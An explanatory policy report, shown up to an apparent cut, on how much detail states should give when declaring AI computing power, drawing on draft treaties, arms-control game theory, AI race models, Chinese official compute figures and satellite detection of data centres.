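# National totals or site lists: how much detail states should declare about their AI computing power

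## What a compute declaration is and what can be left out of it

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement of how much AI computing power it holds. The state may make it to another state, an international body or the public. "Compute" means the processing power of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems. The declaration covers the stock of chips, not how they are used. No rival powers have exchanged such declarations yet, but researchers have drafted agreements that would require them, and arms-control treaties have long required similar statements about warships and missiles.

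A compute declaration can range from a list of every data centre, with its location, chips and their serial numbers, to a single total for the whole country. A detailed list lets inspectors know which sites to visit. But facts that prove compliance can also help a rival in a race or a war, so states have reasons to leave some out. Arms-control scholars call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

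### Why chips

Negotiators who want to limit dangerous AI would ideally define the limit by what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before the system is trained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its reason for using computing power as the available proxy. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt work towards AI far smarter than humans.

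Compute is a fairly convenient proxy. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which sit in buildings, draw a lot of electricity and can be made by very few firms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines. A better training algorithm has no such supply chain, and a researcher can simply memorise it.

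Chips vary in speed, so a plain count of them would be nearly useless. Drafters instead convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia. Scher and colleagues count one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion floating-point operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.) Ten thousand chips that each perform 500 trillion of these operations per second therefore count as roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents.

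The conversion leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also affect what a group of chips can do, so two states with the same total may have rather different hardware. Scher and colleagues judge that these properties matter less than raw speed, but they still include a separate memory limit in their definition of the clusters that states must declare.

### Declaring is not verifying

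A state makes its own declaration. Others then verify it by checking whether the entries are true (correctness) and whether anything is missing (completeness). An inspector can establish correctness for a listed data centre by visiting it and counting the chips. But no number of visits to listed sites can establish completeness, because a hidden site is not on the list.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe an agreement in which most existing chips come under control through the declarations that states make on joining, and detection is used to find whatever remains hidden. They expect detection to be the first part to fail as the facilities that matter get smaller, partly because satellites pick out large data centres much better than small ones. If it fails, inspectors can monitor only the compute that states chose to declare. A long, precise site list can leave out compute just as a national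 total can, so its detail doesn't prove that it is complete.

### Three separate choices

The designers of a declaration must decide how detailed the data will be, when they will be released and who will receive them. A state can be open on one of these choices and restrictive on another, so a single scale of transparency doesn't capture them all.

Compute declarations differ in how much detail they give. The coarsest useful declaration is a national total, which gives one figure for all of a state's covered compute. A capacity band is less precise, since it replaces the figure with a range, such as 1 to 4 million H100-equivalents. A site list gives the location and capacity of each covered facility, identified by name. Site lists vary a lot, because the drafters must decide whether to also ask for chip types, serial numbers and network links.

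A state can report current figures at regular intervals or release them only after a fixed delay. It can also hand over a cryptographic commitment now and the data later. The commitment is a short code that doesn't reveal the data but lets the recipient detect any later change to it.

A declaration may go to the rival, an international body or everyone, and older treaties offer examples of each. Under a classified side agreement to START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union had to share the coordinates of their declared strategic arms with each other but not with the public. States in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty declare facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 of them. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was the most open of the three, since its text named the individual warships that each navy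 had to scrap.

A state can combine these choices in any way. It could give a full site list to an inspectorate now, publish its national total a year late, and send its rival nothing directly. The rival may still learn what the state tells others. It can read anything public immediately, and an international body can keep information from the rival only if the rival has no representatives there.

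### What current proposals ask for

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is close to the most detailed option. Each state would give a register of its chip clusters to a new international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of all the AI chips in those clusters, as well as the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead.

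The declarations would formally go to an international body, but the council overseeing it would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and the parties would take part in monitoring the declared facilities. Each power would presumably learn a great deal about the other's sites. One drawback the plan lists is that verification could leak sensitive information.

Their cut-off for what counts is very low. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would cross the line by accident. The number comes from arithmetic on training time. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 runs at twice its 16-bit speed, and if the chips do useful work half the time, the two factors cancel:

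16 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that rate, someone with 16 undeclared chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty starts to require monitoring of a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans the run. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters this small will probably be hard.

They argue that declarations must include locations because, with present technology, inspectors cannot check what chips are doing without knowing where the chips are. They also doubt that voluntary submission would settle anything, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

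Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, some complete agreements and some studies of verification methods, and find that seven call for a chip location registry. The seven are the treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and verification studies by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. The exception is *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which relies on measures such as production tracking, production caps, export controls and on-site inspectors. Five of the eight also call for reports on how the chips are used, which goes beyond declaring a stock.

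The proposals differ far more on where the line should fall. Four of them set numerical thresholds, which Koopmanschap and Barten collect. The H100-equivalents below for Miotti and Aguirre are their speed limits divided by 989 trillion operations per second, assuming those limits refer to 16-bit arithmetic.

| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Processing speed licensed or monitored above |
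|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100-equivalents) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) |

The bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand. The last column matters most for a declaration, because a threshold of that kind can decide which facilities go on the list. The thresholds in that column range from 16 to about 1,000 H100-equivalents. A lower threshold could make the list much longer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Those counts cover data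 centres of every kind, so a register of AI sites alone would be shorter, but it would presumably grow in a similar way as the threshold fell.

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in the eight proposals into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protection, but none of them covers declared national totals or capacity bands. This is limited evidence that the proposals ignore these coarser forms, because the categories are broad and a proposal could mention totals in passing without getting a separate category for them. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to their treaty that starts with confidence-building and transparency measures, which might include a coarse declaration. Still, the coarser forms have clearly had much less attention than the registry. One likely reason is that several of these proposals are meant to enforce a ban or a strict cap,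 and inspectors need addresses to do that. A declaration meant only to calm fears about the size of a rival's build-up might need less detail.

As of early December 2026, Washington and Beijing have announced neither kind of compute declaration. In September, they decided to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

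### State A and State B

From here on, this report uses an example with invented numbers. State A, the leading power, has more AI capability than State B, the lagging power.

| | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total (H100-equivalents) | 12 million | 1.5 million | 8 to 1 |
| Number of sites | 60 | 20 | 3 to 1 |
| Largest site (H100-equivalents) | 1.4 million | 400,000 | 3.5 to 1 |
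| Average site (H100-equivalents) | 200,000 | 75,000 | 2.7 to 1 |

The number of chips to declare is not unreasonably large. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips (counting chips, not H100-equivalents).

The form of a declaration affects how large the gap between two states looks, even when every figure is correct. If both states declare only national totals, State A appears to have 8 times as much compute as State B. If each declares only its largest site, A appears to have 3.5 times as much. A full site list shows both ratios, and also shows that more than a quarter of B's compute is at one site, compared with about 12% of A's.

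Which ratio matters more depends on the concern. Training one very large model works best on chips with fast links between them, so the largest site is a rough guide to the biggest training run a state could attempt in one place. The total is a better guide to how many AI systems a state can operate at once and how many experiments its researchers can run. This distinction may fade. Koopmanschap and Barten point to training methods that need less bandwidth, which would let a state spread one run over several smaller facilities.

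The table assumes that each state counts the chips on its own territory, whoever owns or rents them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes a similar approach and makes each party responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction. Chinese companies can rent computing power in overseas data centres, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026, according to AsiaOne. Under a territorial rule, those chips would count towards the host country's total and not China's, so a lagging state that rents heavily abroad would look weaker than it is.

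The compute gap can also differ from the capability gap, the difference in what the two states' AI systems can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. If State B's researchers were a year ahead of A's in algorithms, B's 1.5 million H100-equivalents would do the training work of 4.5 million, and the effective gap would shrink from 8 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. If they were a year behind, it would be 24 to 1. Neither a national total nor the most detailed site list would show which of these was true.

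## What leading and lagging powers fear from disclosure

State A has 12 million H100-equivalents and State B has 1.5 million. Both would want to withhold some figures, though mostly for different reasons.

The leading power has more to protect. An enemy could use a list of data-centre addresses to pick targets for sabotage before a war or missile strikes during one. Details of how a company connects its chips and how heavily it uses them could reveal something about its methods to a rival. The leader may also want to hide the size of its lead, because a rival that sees a narrow gap may rush to close it.

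The laggard may fear looking weak. A stronger rival might press harder in negotiations if it knew how little it faced, and allies might start to doubt the laggard's promises. If the laggard has obtained chips despite export controls, a declaration could give that away too. Investigators could use serial numbers to trace the chips back to whoever resold them, and even a national total could be awkward. If legal imports and domestic factories explain only 1.2 million of State B's 1.5 million H100-equivalents, its rival will ask about the other 300,000. (This fear is a guess about motives, though a fairly safe one.)

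| Fear | Who has most reason for it | What would feed it | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or sabotage | Both | Addresses | Giving addresses only to an inspectorate |
| Loss of industrial methods | Leader | Network links, usage records | Declaring which chips exist but not what they do |
| Rival learning the size of the lead | Leader | Current totals | Bands or a delay |
| Weakness inviting pressure | Laggard | Current totals | Bands or a delay |
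| Discovery of smuggled chips | Laggard | Serial numbers, or a total above the known supply | An amnesty for chips held on joining |

A state that fears looking weak gets no help from hiding its site addresses, but it can report its computing capacity as a range. The range doesn't protect a building whose location is public, so a state that fears both looking weak and exposing its sites needs both measures.

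### When a deal can survive monitoring

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned the transparency-security tradeoff into a game between two states. One state may arm, and the other tries to stop it. Call them the builder and the watcher. Either a leading or a lagging power could be the builder. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The watcher either acts against the builder, which ends the game, or offers a split of whatever the two states dispute. Acting can mean war, limited strikes, sanctions or a build-up of its own.
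2. The builder chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If the builder accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. Investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone learns of a success at once.
4. If the investment fails, the watcher still detects it with probability τ. There are no false alarms.

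Disclosure raises τ, because inspectors and reports add to what spies and satellites find. It may also improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict and worsen the builder's.

Without a deal, the builder stays closed only to protect its position in a conflict. It has no reason to hide its arming because, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix, both sides already take the arming for granted in this situation.

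A deal without any cooperative monitoring is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight states give to the next round compared with this one. S is the surplus, the value the two states save by avoiding conflict or costly arming. G is how much better off the builder would be if it armed successfully than if the watcher caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the reward the builder stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right-hand side is its expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

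Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the disputed stakes be worth 1 per round, and let δ be 0.9, which makes them worth 10 over the whole future. In a conflict today, the watcher would get 6.5 and the builder 3, so conflict destroys 0.5, and that is S. A newly armed builder could expect 6, so G is 3. Each attempt at arming costs 0.3 and succeeds 20% of the time. With these values the watcher prefers conflict to letting the builder arm, so both states have something to gain from a deal. The condition becomes

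0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 0.5 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.3

which requires τ to be at least 0.42. If the watcher's spies and satellites would catch only 30% of failed attempts, there is no deal.

Now suppose that opening up raises detection to 60%, but what the inspectors learn moves 0.1 of the conflict value from the builder to the watcher. The watcher then expects 6.6 from a conflict, so a deal must give it at least that much, which leaves less to reward the builder. The required detection rate rises to 47%, but the deal still works because the actual rate is 60%.

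If the leak moves 0.3 instead, the watcher expects 6.8 from a conflict. The builder can always refuse inspections and arm openly, which is worth about 3.27 to it. Together the two states want 10.07 out of a total of 10, so no deal can satisfy both, even if inspectors would catch every attempt to arm in secret.

Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of detection the transparency requirement, and the limit on what monitoring may leak the security requirement. They prove that if monitoring leaked nothing, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This suggests judging each item in a compute declaration by how much it adds to detection and how much it would help an adversary in a fight. A serial number helps inspectors count chips but is of little use to a missile planner, while an address is useful to both.

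### Britain's stocks and Saddam's palaces

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on historical cases, including two in which states resisted inspection while hiding something other than a violation.

Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on land and air forces. Those limits would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly turn airliner factories and conscripts to military use. Britain objected to inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain also worried about what France would learn. It had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. The United States similarly worried that inspections would show Japan how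 weak American defences in the Philippines were. The same powers did agree to limit large warships, without inspections, because spies and newspapers could count battleships well enough.

Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, note that almost all the obstruction happened at sites tied to Saddam Hussein's personal safety, including his palaces and the Special Security Office, whose staff both guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials nevertheless took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

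Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the tradeoff, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion is rather strong, since by their own account Washington was trying to overthrow the regime during those years, and proof of disarmament might not have stopped it. Still, the case shows that a refused visit or a gap in a declaration can be weak evidence of cheating.

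In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers how severe the tradeoff would be for AI chips. He draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They look at how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Missile silos are distinctive and separate from other facilities. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres somewhere between the two. They are large and visible, but a single cluster may serve paying customers, spies and the military.

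Checking a declaration of chips held would probably reveal less than checking a rule about what the chips may do, since an inspector can count chips without seeing the work they perform. States could also protect secrets by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists as a best practice.

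### Does knowing the gap calm a race?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states already know everything about each other's strength except whether the builder is cheating. In practice, a declaration might give them their first reliable information about how far apart they are. Theorists have reached different conclusions about whether such information makes a race safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a pessimistic model in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winning team's safety level. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster, worth zero to everyone. The teams also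 have a level of enmity towards each other, ranging from 0, where nobody minds who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with full enmity, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

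A larger μ means skill matters more and corner-cutting matters less. Two rivals that declare nothing are roughly in the middle row. A perfect declaration of capability would move them to the bottom row, where at μ = 4 the risk is almost three times as high.

If teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety and strong teams feel secure enough not to. The stronger team wins, so the serious danger comes when both are weak. If teams also know each other's capability, even a strong leader cuts corners when its rival is close. At full enmity, a leader whose capability is 0.25 above its rival's chooses a safety level of 0.25, no matter how capable it is. When capabilities are spread widely, two teams are much more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

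Whether openness helps depends heavily on enmity. If enmity falls to 0.5 and μ is 1, making everyone's capability public rather than private lowers the risk from about 56% to about 42%.

The highest score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but made the winner uncertain. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

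exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

With fairly high enmity (0.9) and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. When m is low, the race depends largely on luck, so a state gains little by cutting corners. Two states that can see they are equally capable therefore quickly become more careful as m falls. When capabilities are private, a state's safety choice is less sensitive to m, so the risk falls more slowly.

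Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will treat an AI race as decisive when they are confident about how to make progress. If that is right, compute declarations are most informative when more chips reliably mean better AI, which is also when small leads matter most and openness between close rivals is most dangerous. This is an inference from the model, and the declarations would reveal only part of each state's capability. But it suggests that State A, with eight times as much compute as State B, has less to fear from publishing its total than a leader with a 10% edge would.

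A wide gap does not always lower the risk either. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. According to a summary of that model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. The basic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues can hide the danger from a desperate laggard. In a fully decisive race with an enmity of 0.9, the laggard never chooses a safety level above 0.1, but this does no harm because it always loses and only the winner deploys the technology. In another version, they counted the loser's safety too, and the more it counted, the more dangerous the race became. That version seems closer to AI, since both powers would be training and running large models.

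In the laboratory, people behave somewhat like the desperate laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The state of the competition explained their unsafe choices better than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk did. The participants were individuals in a game, not governments.

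Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the launch of Sputnik in 1957 with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority. The Soviet launch changed that, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. South Africa carried out no public test, and it assembled its first weapon in 1979 and another five by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they aren't much of a test of it.

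### Why a weaker state may prefer doubt

A laggard that has broken no rule may still want its rival to remain unsure of its capabilities. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that decides in secret whether to invest in advanced weapons, and then whether to let in inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove, which does not want to attack; a hawk, which attacks regardless; or an opportunist, which attacks if it knows that the small power is unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces.

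Under full disclosure, an unarmed small power is vulnerable to opportunistic states, so it always tries to arm. If it can refuse inspections, those states have to guess whether it is armed, and some of them hold back. This uncertainty gives the small power some of the deterrence of a weapon without the expense, so it may decide not to buy one.

The big power can also gain from ambiguity. When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity makes the small power so much less likely to arm that even opportunists prefer not to know whether it has. But if weapons are so expensive that the small power would stay unarmed even under full disclosure, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. When weapons are cheap, the small power arms too often for ambiguity to be worth it, and some opportunists would rather know. Ambiguity is also risky for the small power, because an opportunist that is guessing may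 attack it even when it is armed.

The argument applies only partly to compute. A state can use a hidden weapon to punish an invader, but it mostly can't use a hidden data centre that way. State B also wants chips for its economy, so keeping A in doubt would let it avoid fewer purchases than a state that wants missiles only for deterrence could avoid.

Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Saddam Hussein, citing a 2006 study by Woods and colleagues in which he refuses to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons because he thinks doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman reject a version of this account, in which he wanted to deter Iran, and cite Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports it. The disagreement matters to anyone designing a declaration because more trustworthy inspectors might have helped if he feared spies among them, but no inspection procedure could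 have helped if he feared the truth getting out.

In a longer-running case, China has used secrecy about its nuclear arsenal since its first test in 1964 to make up for a force that was small and vulnerable, according to The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014). The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang explains China's deterrent in terms of "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker who strikes first can't be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. Secrecy about numbers and locations presumably adds to that doubt.

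On this reasoning, a state should become more open as its forces become safer from attack, and for a while China seemed to follow this pattern. Li (2016), another Chinese scholar, wrote that China had made its nuclear policy and practices more transparent in recent years, though not systematically enough. APLN's *China's Nuclear Policy* (2020) describes China as becoming subtly and gradually more transparent while making limited efforts to help its force survive an attack.

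In an essay that Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarised in May 2026, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao attributes China's nuclear build-up largely to a belief that perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness. China's stockpile may pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. If Zhao is right, decades of secrecy did not stop China from looking weak, or at least did not convince its leaders that it had. A state that lags in computing power would find it even harder to hide its weakness, because a large data centre is much easier to spot than a missile in a tunnel.

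### What a total can leak, and what it can correct

Daley warns that even coarse figures reveal sensitive information. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. If they exchanged only aggregate reports, each could still combine the other's reports with satellite images and information on power consumption, hiring, publications and supply chains. A series of reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival can also store the data and analyze it later with better AI.

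His examples involve repeated reports on how chips perform, so a yearly total of chips held should reveal less, though still something. Suppose State A's analysts estimate from satellite images that 19 of State B's 20 sites hold 1.42 million H100-equivalents. If B then declares a total of 1.5 million, they can subtract to estimate that the last site holds 80,000, without having seen it. But a 10% error in their estimate for the 19 sites would be 142,000, which is more than the last site holds. This method becomes more accurate as satellite images improve.

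Daley also describes a feedback loop in which fear of such inferences makes a state disclose less, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, and that request renews the fear. He wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the other side has collected. There is at least one precedent. Coe and Vaynman recount that, for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor for a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Nobody knows yet whether something similar would work for AI data centres against a determined state.

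Daley's other objection is about motive, which better filters won't address. Advance warning appeals to both powers only if neither expects a temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If the leader does expect this, the laggard would still welcome the warning, but the leader would be giving away its advantage and would have little reason to join, however well the agreement protects its secrets.

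*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who can each race towards superintelligence or pause. When both are confident that superintelligence can be built, the frontrunner becomes self-assured and the laggard desperate. Moderate uncertainty about the technology makes a pause rational for both under a wider range of conditions. A count of the rival's chips would do little to remove that uncertainty.

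The best argument for disclosure is that states often imagine something worse than the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a 1947 *Newsweek* article in which Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, the Americans had learned that the Soviets had only 4, while they themselves had 40.

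Secrecy can also keep a race going even when everyone would like to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms. When the risk of disaster is high enough compared with the profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will quit first.

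Correcting a fear doesn't guarantee restraint, however. The United States knew by 1961 that it was far ahead in missiles, yet it had more than 1,000 of them by 1965. The programme was presumably already hard to stop by 1961, so accurate figures might have done more good a few years earlier.

The Soviet leadership had helped to create the fear. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up the race. His boast was a kind of declaration that nobody could check. In *Enemies in Agreement*, which catalogues about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that states that already cooperate can settle for light reporting, while rivals that expect cheating will risk a deal only with extensive monitoring. By that argument, Washington and Beijing would want a way to check even a single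 declared total before it eased either side's fears.

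## What can be checked with and without a site list

How well one state could check another's declared total depends on what it already knows about the other's compute. Outside analysts have counted a good part of the world's AI compute without any state's help, and a declaration reveals only what they have not already counted.

### Sites, chips and owners

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as all of State B. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, holds about 1.02 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the list's share of the world's AI compute at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

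That share has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of only 15% from November 2025, when 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A state that wants to keep its site addresses secret should expect outsiders to find more of them each year.

A search for a data centre usually starts with a news story or a document. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. To estimate a site's size, they count the cooling units visible from above and work back from the heat removed to the power used and the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha,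 this gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Epoch AI expects its power estimate for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. It once estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

Researchers can also count chips from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many chips the main designers have delivered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then assigns those chips to buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this work traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to individual companies. It assigned another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

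An inspector can't tell where a chip is or who uses it from its owner alone. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the chips they used, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad.

### American sites and Chinese totals

American sites are easier to find than those elsewhere. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, all of which publish accounts, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. American local governments tend to put permits online, and air-quality permits often give the number and size of a site's backup generators. Such documents can be hard to get in other countries. In China, the electrical substations that help analysts recognise a data centre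 are also often indoors.

Outsiders can still find a Chinese site and estimate its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. In early November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the site's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Based on the latest figure for Colossus 2, the share would be closer to 5.5%.

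The two sites also show why power gives only an uncertain estimate of compute. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 only about 0.84. An analyst who measured the power correctly but guessed the wrong chips could misestimate the compute by a factor of 2.5. A site list that gave chip types would remove this error.

Some researchers already withhold details about China's AI computing systems. *GPU Clusters*, an older database of AI computing sites by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, lists the Chinese systems without names and with rounded specifications.

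China is more open than the United States about its national total. It regularly publishes a figure for what it calls intelligent computing capacity. The United States publishes no single figure because private companies own most American infrastructure and measure it in different ways, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

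*我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives the latest Chinese total as 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.) The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave 1,880 EFLOPS for the end of March and specified 16-bit arithmetic. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025.

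There are two figures for the end of June. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the director of China's National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2,400 EFLOPS, while *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*, an article on a government plan, gives 2,185 EFLOPS. If all these figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, they convert as follows.

| Date | Official Chinese figure (EFLOPS) | H100-equivalents |
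|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.9 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | 2.2 or 2.4 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

A declared national total would therefore add little to what Beijing already publishes, apart from an agreed definition and perhaps a right to check the figure. A site list would add far more. Beijing could probably draw one up fairly quickly, because a national monitoring platform had connected 1,370 of the 1,880 EFLOPS by March, according to CGTN. In the United States, an official total would be new, but a site list would add less because outsiders already know the addresses of many of the largest sites.

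Outsiders can also measure part of the capability gap by running benchmarks on the models each country's companies have released, though not on those that laboratories keep private. The capability gap need not match the compute gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, but that figure alone doesn't show how far behind its models are.

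### How small a site can satellites find?

A rival without a site list has to find the sites itself, most obviously by satellite. The main evidence on how well this works comes from a classifier by Joshua Clymer (2025) that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and none of the smaller ones.

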